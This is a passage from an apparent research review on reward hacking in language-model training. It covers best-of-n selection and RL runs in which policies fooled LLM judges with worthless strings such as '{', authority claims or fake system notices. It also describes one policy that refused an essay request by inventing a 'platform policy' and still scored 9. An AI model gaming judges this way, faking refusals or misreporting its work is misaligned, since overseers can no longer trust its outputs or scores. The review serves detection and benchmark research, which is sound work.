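Best-of-n selection applies optimization pressure without any training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. Raising n increases the pressure.

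Take the judge that rewards self-praise, and suppose that a share p of the policy's answers praise themselves. If the bonus outweighs every difference in clean score, the output is free of self-praise only when all n answers are. So

prevalence = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If no two answers tie, the KL between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n. With a smaller bonus, a good plain answer can beat a self-praising one, so prevalence is lower. The next table assumes p = 1% and normally distributed clean scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups.

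| n | KL (nats) | Prevalence, α = 0.3 | Prevalence, α = 0.5 | Prevalence, α = 1.0 | Prevalence, bonus always decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 7% | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 13% | 30% | 47% | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 23% | 60% | 92% | 92% |

This is close to what a graded scale requires, because prevalence rises with both bonus size and n, and most values are well away from 0 and 100%. The levels are also easy to reproduce because best-of-n involves no training, so repeated measurements differ only by sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If experimenters log the clean score and the bonus separately, they can generate 256 answers per prompt once and calculate the whole table by re-sorting them.

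Harm need not keep rising with n as prevalence does. Without a bonus, selection would raise the average clean score by 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57 at the three values of n. With a bonus that always decides the winner, the gains are only 0.30, 0.26 and 0.17, because a mediocre answer that praises itself beats an excellent one that doesn't. Between n = 16 and n = 256, the proxy reward rises while the clean score falls, which meets the working definition of reward hacking. At much larger n, the clean score would recover, since the judge could then choose the best of many self-praising answers.

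Best-of-n selection can only choose among outputs the policy already produces. If self-praise starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, even n = 256 raises it to only 2.5%. Every level also comes from the same weights, so the series can test detectors that read outputs, but not those that look for changes in training logs or in a model's internals.

### How long a rare flaw stays invisible

The same arithmetic applies to flaws that nobody planted. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, consider a judge that misjudges a random share π of answers, which they call the contamination rate. The misjudged answers are no better or worse than the others on average. If none of the N candidates is contaminated, the faulty judge picks the same answer as a sound one. The expected quality of their choices therefore differs by at most

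(range of possible quality) × (1 − (1 − π)^N)

which is never more than the range times Nπ. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and an evaluator would overlook a difference of 0.05. A contamination rate of 0.1% is then certain to escape notice up to N = 50, and halving the rate doubles this window to N = 100. The flaw may stay hidden for longer, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the damage. A bonus for self-praise fits this description, with π equal to the policy's starting prevalence, as long as self-praise is unrelated to quality.

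Whether quality eventually falls depends on how extreme the judge's errors can be. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality, larger n always helps. If very large errors are common enough, selecting the highest score eventually does almost no better than picking at random. Gui and colleagues also prove that a best-of-n curve measured up to some n cannot rule out a fall at larger n, so results up to n = 64 can't show that a judge is reliable at n = 1,000.

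They then looked for falls in correctness with real reward models, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six were on the same set of programming problems. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, showed the classic rise and fall there, with correctness peaking at N = 2 and dropping by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others significantly reduced correctness from the start, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation.

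As a check, the researchers included a deliberately shallow scorer based on verbosity. Its top answers were worse than average on all five tasks, so the method can detect a crude bias. This makes the small number of failures among the learned models more credible, at least for N up to 32.

The results transfer poorly between policies. On the programming problems, the top answers that Eurus-RM-7B chose from Llama 3 8B were 13.0 points better than average, while those it chose from Claude 3 Haiku were 12.7 points worse. The other five failing reward models also helped with some policies and hurt with others. The definition of a dose therefore has to include the policy as well as the judge and n.

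The format of the judge's input can also matter. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, one reward model's accuracy peaked at N = 64 when it was given the question and answer together. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen six points by N = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder while keeping the usual conversation format produced no clear fall, so the change of format may have contributed more than the missing question.

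### When the reference judge is fooled too

All the curves so far rely on a trustworthy measure of real quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show what can happen when training continues past the point where that measure is reliable. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before giving a score from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train two kinds of smaller judge. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. The team then trained three policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, by default without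 a KL penalty. The gold judge scored checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge hacked it. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, much as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Giving a non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt did not prevent hacking. Policies trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge declined less severely.

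With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Because the scores kept rising, these policies showed no reward hacking by the usual test.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, the Llama policy refused, citing "platform policy". It then inserted a marker to suggest that its response was over, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. The gold judge accepted all of this in its reasoning and gave the response a 9. The policy did the same in more than 100 examples that they inspected by hand. Warning the judge about such tricks in its instructions did not help. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat the reference model on about 90% of creative writing prompts.

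A rising gold score therefore doesn't show that a policy is clean. In this run, measured quality probably rose fastest when the policy found a trick that worked on both judges. A detector that flagged the policy at that point would have been right, but judged against the gold scores, it would have been counted as a false alarm. Planted preferences reduce this risk because experimenters can count the planted feature directly, but a policy can still inflate the clean score.

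A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how much hacking it will produce in training, so experimenters can't use agreement scores to set the amount of hacking. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge reached 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9, but gold scores collapsed only for policies trained against the non-reasoning judge. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had skipped the imitation stage, scored nearly the same as the first, at 85.1, but gold scores collapsed for the policies trained against it.

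Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against the largest non-reasoning judge with KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.1. All the runs showed similar hacking, so adding a penalty does not by itself create a graded series. This counts against the prediction that a penalty should hold policies at intermediate levels of hacking. Part of the reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can weaken a penalty. The tested penalties may also all have been too small for this judge.

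### Steps, KL or n

A common scale would be easier to build if one number measured the amount of optimization in every experiment. Training steps vary in size, so they are comparable only between runs that share a model, a learning rate, a batch size and a set of prompts. In the digit-copying experiment by Moya, Thornley and Lin, hacks took over almost completely within 20 small rounds, while the policies of Liu and colleagues needed hundreds of much larger steps to discover their fake refusals. Detectors that watch a run still need to track steps, because they have to raise an alarm at a particular step.

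KL measures how much the policy has changed, whatever the training recipe. Gao and colleagues found that it gives clean trends within one method, but that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection, both to improve quality and to degrade it. They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, since a policy can change a great deal in ways unrelated to reward.

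For a planted preference, KL can be a misleading measure of reward hacking even within one method. In the best-of-n table, KL is 4.55 nats at n = 256 for every bonus, but prevalence ranges from 23% to 92%. KL also reflects every other change in the policy, not just the shortcut. A policy that changed only how often it praised itself could go from 1% to 47% prevalence with a KL of 1.5 nats. Best-of-64 selection with a decisive bonus reaches the same prevalence with a KL of 3.17 nats, because it also selects for clean quality.

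The number of candidates, n, is exact and easy to repeat, but it has no counterpart in a training run. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward as another possible axis, and their curves for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning looked more alike when plotted against it. With a planted bonus, however, the same rise in proxy reward can come from a small bonus on many answers, a large bonus on a few, or better answers.

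None of these measures works as a common axis. Steps are the best quantity to vary when training under a fixed recipe, and n is the best for selection. To place policies from both on one scale, experimenters would have to label them by the measured prevalence of the shortcut and, separately, by the harm relative to a control without the bonus.

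## Predicting onset from exposure: 36 training runs against flawed judges

Unless experimenters planted a judge's flaw themselves, they have to measure its strength. One measure is the acceptance rate, or how often the judge marks a given worthless answer as correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time.

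A policy may not exploit a flaw even if the judge often accepts answers that use it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained policies on mathematics problems with two judges that each compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the other was a version of it that they had trained further for judging. This training made the judge more accurate, but after about 450 iterations the policy began to exploit it by answering with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The policy did not exploit the original judge, although that judge accepted empty symbols in 24% of tests and gibberish in 21%. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the flaws.

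Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested a more specific explanation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so the relevant quantity is the product of the two rates, which they call exposure. They measured exposure before training in 36 main and ten follow-up runs, then checked which shortcut the policy exploited first and when.

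### Fourteen worthless answers and seven judges

The shortcuts belong to 14 families, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The researchers represented nearly every family by one fixed string, such as "{", "True", "C'est correct" or "Thought process:". For gibberish they used fresh random characters each time. Three longer strings come up again below:

- an authority claim: "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct."
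- a bare assurance that the answer is correct and that some theorems prove it
- a fake system notice that tells the judge to approve the answer

To measure acceptance rates, Lyu and colleagues submitted every string to every judge as the answer to each of 471 problems. Each judge used the same prompt and settings in training as in this audit. All the training problems had whole-number answers, so a program could check correctness more reliably than a second language model could. Simple rules could recognize the 14 families. Two people labelled 150 outputs without seeing the labels the rules had produced, and their labels matched the rules' labels every time.

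The four core judges ranged from easily fooled to almost never fooled, and included both judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. The researchers held out three more judges to test whether the findings would transfer. They required each of these to accept at least one string about 10% of the time, so they excluded Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model that accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems. The held-out results therefore apply to other flawed judges, but don't show how common such flaws are.

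The researchers built a hard pool and an easy pool of problems by having the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, try each of 21,845 candidate problems eight times. Problems it solved once or twice went into the hard pool, and those it solved five to seven times went into the easy pool. Each pool had 2,229 problems for training and 100 for evaluation.

### Seeding the shortcuts

The untouched policy wrote one of these strings in only 19 of its 174,760 answers, counting all 14 families. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, fewer than 3% of training steps with 256 answers would have contained a rewarded shortcut.

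Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensity artificially. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers and replaced some of these with the worthless strings. They split the 14 families at random into three groups and made three starting policies, rotating the doses in an arrangement known as a Latin square:

| Group of families | Starting policy 0 | Starting policy 1 | Starting policy 2 |
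|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| C | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Each percentage is the share of the 2,000 examples that one family replaced. Since every family gets every dose once, the design separates the effect of the dose from that of the judge's bias toward a particular string. The drawback is that all 14 families compete in the same run, and together they replaced about a quarter of the examples.

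The 36 main runs consist of 24 core runs (four judges, two pools, three starting policies), nine runs with the held-out judges on hard problems, and three control runs without seeded strings. The controls used the most vulnerable judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on hard problems. All three seeded runs with that judge and pool led to exploitation, but none of the controls did.

### From two rates to a predicted step

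Every run lasted 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. In each step the policy answered 32 problems eight times, which makes 256 answers, so

exposure per step = 256 × propensity × acceptance rate

In one follow-up run, the starting policy wrote the authority claim in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33, meaning that a little over three authority claims were expected to be rewarded in each early step. The same policy wrote the bare assurance in 0.59% of its answers, so its exposure was 1.35 even though the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The policy went on to exploit the authority claim, which had the higher exposure, whereas acceptance rates alone would have suggested that the assurance was the greater danger.

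To find when exploitation began, the researchers tested the policy every ten steps on the 100 evaluation problems, with two answers per problem. They measured the share of answers that belonged to a family, were wrong, and fooled the judge. An exploitation event occurs when this share is at least five percentage points (ten of the 200 answers) above its starting value in two consecutive tests. The first of those tests marks the onset.

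A line fitted to the first events in the main runs relates exposure to onset, using natural logarithms:

log(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × log(exposure)

This is close to dividing 281 by the exposure. For an exposure of 3.33, it predicts onset at step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. The observed onset was step 60.

### A dose-response curve for timing

The main runs produced 14 events in 12 runs. The Spearman correlation between exposure and onset, which compares only rank orders, was −0.84, so higher exposure went with earlier onset. The correlation was much weaker for the acceptance rate alone (−0.43) and for propensity alone (−0.51). The slope of −1.03 means doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. This agrees with the simple model of training without a KL penalty, in which a feature that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as long to take off.

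One explanation for the slope is that exploitation takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards. The exploited families had accumulated between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before their events. That range is too wide for a fixed count to predict onset precisely, but narrow enough to make onset depend mainly on how quickly rewards arrive. Rewards arrived faster as training went on because each one made the string more common. The families that set off the first event in each run accumulated rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate implied by their initial exposure.

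Exposure did even better at predicting which shortcut would come first. The first family to have an event had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it led on neither rate, only on their product. Exposure's advantage over acceptance rate was smaller across all the families in the core runs. For a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited family, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for acceptance rate. The judge audit therefore already provides much of the information, and propensity matters most when several strings easily get past the judge.

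Results for the core judges on hard problems also help to explain what Huang and colleagues saw.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Acceptance of worthless strings | Runs with an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | "{" 63%, "Thought process:" 61% | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | "{" 13%, "Thought process:" 37% | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 96.7% | bare assurance 90%, authority claim 61% | 3 of 3 |
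| xVerify-0.5B-I | 98.5% | at most 0.4% for any string | 0 of 3 |

The first two rows show the judges that Huang and colleagues compared. In each pair of runs, both judges trained the same starting policy, so the policy's ability can't explain the difference. The further-trained judge accepted the critical strings more often. The original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 with only one of the three starting policies, and only that policy exploited the judge.

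That number, 1.92 rewarded responses per step, is the lowest exposure at which any family had an event in the main runs. Lyu and colleagues derived it from those runs, so it was bound to fit them. The held-out judges provide a real test. In eight of the nine runs with those judges, the level correctly predicted whether an event would occur. In the ninth, a family with an exposure of 2.74 had no event. The level probably depends on the length of the runs, though. By the timing formula, a family with an exposure of 1.0 would not reach onset until about step 280, just before training stopped.

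The level also explains why only 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems had an event. In eight of the other nine, no family reached 1.92. The missing events therefore barely weaken exposure as a predictor, but they matter for a graded scale, because exposure in these runs mainly grades how early onset comes. Low exposure yielded policies with no detectable event rather than policies that hacked a little. Families that passed the level usually crowded out their competitors. Nine of the ten families on hard problems that passed 1.92 without an event lost to one with higher exposure in the same run.

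Even as a scale of dates, it is coarse. The 90% window for a single run extends from about half the predicted step to almost twice it. Two doses have separate windows only if their exposures differ by a factor of about 3.4 or more. A family seeded at 4% can't have an exposure much above ten, which is about five times the 1.92 level. That range allows at most two clearly separate onset dates.

The seeding dose alone gave a weaker result. In the core runs, events occurred in none of the 112 combinations of run and family at the 0.3% dose, in two at 1.2%, and in seven at 4.0%. The counts rise with dose, as expected, but the test for an effect of dose gave p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test had little power because half of the core runs used easy problems, one judge was almost impossible to fool, and one family's success prevented others from having events. All nine events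 also occurred in only four families, so the lowest p-value the test could have given was 0.017.

### Two shortcuts at a time

With 14 families in each run, a quarter of the preparatory training examples were worthless answers, far more than ordinary training data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six more starting policies with only two seeded families each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. This is closer to the 1% contamination that was enough to bring hacking back in Countdown-Code, a coding testbed. In every pair, the policy wrote one string more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The researchers recorded their predictions before training.

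| Judge | String with the higher exposure | Exposure, versus the other string | Predicted onset | Observed onset | Later event for the other string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | authority claim | 3.33 vs 1.35 | 82 | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | authority claim | 3.37 vs 0.89 | 81 | 50 | step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 4.33 vs 1.46 | 62 | 40 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 4.55 vs 1.24 | 59 | 40 | step 170 |
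| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | bare assurance | 3.23 vs 1.43 | 84 | 60 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | bare assurance | 3.66 vs 1.55 | 74 | 50 | none |

The string with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Acceptance rates alone would have predicted the wrong string in the first four, and propensity alone in the last two. These runs are the best evidence that both factors matter, because the researchers chose pairs for which the two factors predicted different strings.

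The predicted onset steps were less accurate. Every onset fell inside its 90% window, but all six came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 of the predicted step. If the formula were well calibrated for these runs, all six would fall on the same side of the prediction only about 3% of the time. Onset came after a similar number of rewards as before, 378 to 670, but the exploited strings received them at 2.1 to 3.4 times their initial exposure. Perhaps a string spreads faster when it has one seeded competitor instead of 13, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Whatever the cause, a timing curve fitted to one mixture of shortcuts needs to be recalibrated before it is used to predict onset in another.

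These six runs also come closest to true repeats. The main runs have none, because each of the three seeds has a different arrangement of doses. In these six, each pair of strings and judge ran twice, from separately prepared starting policies with the same seeding shares. The two onsets were at steps 60 and 50 for the first pair, 40 and 40 for the second, and 60 and 50 for the third. Tests ran only every ten steps, so closer agreement would be hard to detect.

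Two runs per setting is a small sample, and onset varied more in a much larger set of repeated runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems in which the policy could cheat the tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers cheated. For eight training recipes with ten runs each, they repeatedly used the median onset of five runs to predict that of the other five. The average error was 23.5%, and for one ordering of the problems it was 45%.

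In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier ones with one string masked, so that a rule always rejected it. This imitates a developer who patches a known flaw. Two of the masks blocked the string that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same shortcut as before. The other two blocked the string that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy switched to another string, and onset came only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited string in three of the four runs, while the acceptance rate did so in none.

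The failed prediction was for the fake system notice. It had higher exposure than the authority claim, which the policy exploited. But the judge accepted the notice only 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers in general. Exposure counts the rewards a shortcut earns but doesn't compare them with the rewards for other answers.

### Why easy problems blocked the shortcuts

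The same omission explains the largest effect in the study. All the events in the main runs occurred on hard problems. The core runs contain 12 pairs with the same judge and starting policy but different problem pools. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on easy problems. Even families with exposures of up to 9.4 stayed flat on easy problems, although the timing formula predicts onset before step 30.

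Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to a share q of the eight answers in a GRPO group and 0 to the others. An accepted answer is 1 − q above the average. The software estimates the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, as is usual for samples, which gives √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* divides by eight, so its version lacks the factor of 7/8.

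The advantage is 1.87 at q = 0.20 and 0.69 at q = 0.65. These values of q are typical of the two pools. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted shortcut therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The difference would remain without the division, since the advantage would still be about 0.8 on hard problems and less than 0.4 on easy ones.

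A smaller advantage might delay exploitation, but the difference is too small to explain why it never occurred. With an exposure of 9.4, onset should have come well before step 100 even at 2.6 times the predicted delay. The rest of the explanation is that a judge also rejects shortcuts, and a rejected answer has a negative advantage. Averaged over both outcomes, the push towards a shortcut is proportional to

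(acceptance rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a string that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the expression equals 0.94 if the judge accepts 22% of all answers, and training makes the string more common. If the judge accepts 64% of all answers, the expression equals −0.06, and training makes the string slightly rarer. On an easy problem, honest answers usually earn the same reward as the shortcut, so the shortcut has little or no advantage. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this expression by propensity, the product ranked exploited families above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time in the core runs, compared with 97.4% for exposure. They treat this as a secondary analysis because it was not among their five main tests.

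The two pools also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause, but the gap in acceptance was present even among problems from a single source. Difficulty can affect propensity too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models games with built-in ways to cheat and found that most models cheated more often as the games became harder. The two-pool experiment partly controls for this, because the researchers measured propensity separately in each pool.

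Easy problems may not offer the same protection against a planted bonus. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model got a hidden reward for using the word "silver" while it followed visible writing rules. Hacking came sooner when the visible task was too easy or too hard. With seven rules that the model could gradually learn to follow, "silver" appeared in half of its answers after 77 steps. It reached that rate after 47 steps when it already satisfied the visible rule perfectly, and after 38 when it had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed.

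The two results are compatible because the two flaws change the reward in different ways. A judge that accepts a worthless answer gives it the same reward as a correct one, so on an easy problem the shortcut can at best match the reward that most of the group already gets. A bonus is added to the task reward, so it can still make rewards differ when every answer does the task perfectly. Prompt difficulty is therefore part of the dose for both kinds of flaw, but experimenters can't assume that its effect on one kind will hold for the other.

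### When a second shortcut takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, and its predictions apply only up to the first event. In six of the runs, a second family had an event later. Three of these runs had two seeded strings, and in all three the second string had replaced the first by step 300. The replacement strings had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, below the level at which any family had an event in the main runs.

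The cause is again the comparison within groups. Early in training, most answers are honest attempts, and the judge accepts only about a fifth of these on hard problems, so a string it accepts 61% of the time does much better. Once that string makes up most of each group, the group's average approaches 61% and the string loses its advantage. Another string with a 90% acceptance rate is then well above average and can spread, as long as the policy still writes it sometimes. In all six runs, the later string had the higher acceptance rate.

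Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive similar dynamics for GRPO in general and compare them to natural selection. The outcome can depend heavily on whether the rarer string survives, as the two runs with the authority claim and the bare assurance show. In one, the assurance had an event 20 steps after the claim did and eventually replaced it. In the other, the assurance had disappeared from the outputs, and the authority claim persisted to the end.

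These were the near-repeats whose first onsets agreed closely, at steps 50 and 60. With "{" and "Thought process:", the first onsets were identical, but the second string had its event at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other. The timing of the first exploitation was much more repeatable than what happened afterwards. In a run with a takeover, a detector that searches for the first string would show hacking rising and then falling, although the policy had moved to a string that fooled the judge more often. To produce a graded label, experimenters therefore have to add up the use of all known shortcuts at each checkpoint.

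### How far exposure carries over

The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on one kind of mathematics problem. The 33 seeded main runs share three starting policies, so they are not 33 independent tests. There are nine starting policies when those with two strings are included. For all nine, exposure correctly predicted the first shortcut in every run with an event. The acceptance rate did so for two and propensity for four. The ranking is therefore well supported, but the timing formula is based on 12 first events from three starting policies.

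The more serious limit is that propensity was raised artificially, because in ordinary training the dangerous shortcuts may be too rare to measure. The researchers estimated each policy's propensities from 4,000 answers, and a string absent from all of them could still have an exposure as high as 0.19. Researchers at EleutherAI tried to estimate how often rare exploits occur more efficiently, by starting the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely and correcting for how improbable that text was. Early in training, their estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, partly because the first exploits mostly arose from innocent-looking reasoning.

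A hack can spread even when initial exposure is very low. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using the word "Tuesday". At first the word appeared in 0.16% of the stories, or about one story in every five batches of 128, which is an exposure of 0.2. After 100 steps it appeared in 47.7% of the stories and was still spreading. The learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, so each reward could change the policy much more. A threshold such as 1.92 is therefore specific to the training recipe.

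The inverse relation between exposure and time did not hold there either. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start, but it reached half of the stories only about four times as fast, after 11 steps compared with 45. This would make sense if the policy takes longer to find rarer words, but every word takes about the same time to spread once found. The lowest frequencies are also uncertain, since they correspond to only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories.

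Exposure also doesn't account for the size of a bonus. A judge with a planted preference rewards the feature almost every time, so the acceptance rate is near 100% and exposure reduces to propensity. Yet propensity doesn't always predict the timing, since Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial rate of hacking can take longer to reach onset. Onset came earlier when they sampled more answers per problem, which raises exposure, or put the easy problems first. Putting easy problems first may have this effect because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

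Sometimes high exposure leads to no growth. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model for 400 steps on 250 programming tasks with weak tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed a much larger set. Much like exposure, this count combines propensity and acceptance. It predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the overall share of such rewards did not rise over the 400 steps, and the model did about as well on new tasks as one trained with the stronger tests. In Zhang's words, this pre-training audit predicts "exposure, not final damage". The wrong programs also varied, and all 55 in the largest category were different, so there was probably no single trick that training could spread from task to task, as it could with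 a lone "{".

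## Training runs in which the exploit never appeared, appeared once or came back

In several runs, including Zhang's coding run, a policy trained on a flawed reward never exploited it, or did so only for a while. These runs matter because a dose can stand for a level of hacking only if it reliably produces that level. An exploit can fail to appear because the policy never happens to try it, in which case repeating the run helps. The particular model may also be slow to take up the exploit, in which case each model needs its own dose-response curve. Or the code may have a fault, in which case repeated runs may all give the same wrong result.

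### How likely a run is to miss a rare exploit

Suppose a policy produces an exploit in a share p of its responses, and this share stays constant until the exploit first appears. The chance that it never appears in N responses is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

Prime Intellect's keyword runs each contained 12,800 responses (100 steps of 128). Wu and Tang (2026) trained coding models on 51,200 responses (200 steps of 256) in *From Rebound to Remedy*, and the runs by Lyu and colleagues contained 76,800 (300 steps of 256). The table gives the chance that a run of each length never contains the exploit.

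| Starting rate of the exploit | 12,800 responses | 51,200 responses | 76,800 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 88% | 60% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 95% | 93% |

An exploit that starts in one in 1,000 responses is almost certain to appear in any of these runs, and one that starts in one in a million probably won't. Between those rates, whether a run contains the exploit depends largely on chance. At one in 100,000, four repeats of the longest run would all contain the exploit or all miss it only 13% of the time. The timing would also vary widely. At that rate, with 256 responses per step, the exploit would first appear after 391 steps on average, but a tenth of runs would contain it by step 41 and another tenth would still lack it at step 899.

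The rarest word in Prime Intellect's experiments, "Tuesday", would have appeared about 20 times per run even if training had not made it more common. Most runs of that length would never contain a word that starts at one in 100,000, so the experiments don't support extending Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is "no rarity floor for hacks" to words that rare.

A few appearances may not be enough to start exploitation either. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy without seeded shortcuts against one of their most easily fooled judges. The policy wrote five of the worthless strings in 76,800 responses, an average of one every 60 steps, and never went on to exploit the judge. In their seeded runs, exploitation began at 1.92 rewarded responses per step. Wang, Hao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for CHERRL, their environment with planted preferences. Two of its eight runs with a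 bonus of 0.5 never led to hacking, and they suggest that the exploits were too rare.

### One takeoff in a sweep of 16 runs

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found reward hacking by accident while training models to recognise unanswerable questions. Su trained four models with GRPO, using four reward mixtures for each, for a total of 16 runs. For one of the rewards, GPT-4o compared the models' answers to factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset with reference answers.

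In the run that trained Qwen3-4B on this reward alone, nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that was not in the training data. None of the other 15 runs showed this rise.

Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% passed this check. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%, so the check is not generally stricter than the judge. Su also had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times, and it marked an average of 33.1% correct with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which rules out chance variation between rounds of grading as the explanation. Su does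 not explain why GPT-4o marked only about a third of this sample correct when the training curve reached 95%, so the run is good evidence that hacking occurred but poor evidence of how much.

The policy had begun to write headers, bullet points and sections titled "Key context". To test whether these raised the judge's scores, Su asked GPT-4o to add such formatting to each model's answers without changing their content, then graded them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The hacking policy's HotpotQA score fell by 4 points, as expected if its formatting already suited the judge. But its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, nearly as much as the other models' scores did, and fell slightly only when GPT-5 did the reformatting. The test is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o favours formatted answers than that the policy had fully exploited this bias. The reformatting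 model may also have corrected some answers, and a word match on the reformatted answers could have ruled that out.

"One in 16" understates how often training on GPT-4o's grades alone leads to hacking. Of the 16 runs, four used only a mathematics reward and eight mixed GPT-4o's grades with other rewards. The other four, each with a different model, trained only on GPT-4o's grades for factual questions, and one of those models, Qwen3-4B, hacked. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 80%. Su ran each combination only once, so nobody knows whether Qwen3-4B would hack again with a different random seed.

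Su then replaced the judge and has seen no hacking in many more runs since. These runs don't cleanly test whether the original result replicates, because Su also varied the models, data and prompts. The original judge used a long prompt with worked examples and had some randomness in its output, while the new one uses a five-line prompt with the randomness turned off. The new judge may lack the bias, or the original takeoff may have been a rare accident, and either would explain the clean runs. To tell which, Su would have to repeat the Qwen3-4B run several times with the old judge, then use the same seeds with the new one.

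### Models that hack in one testbed and not in another

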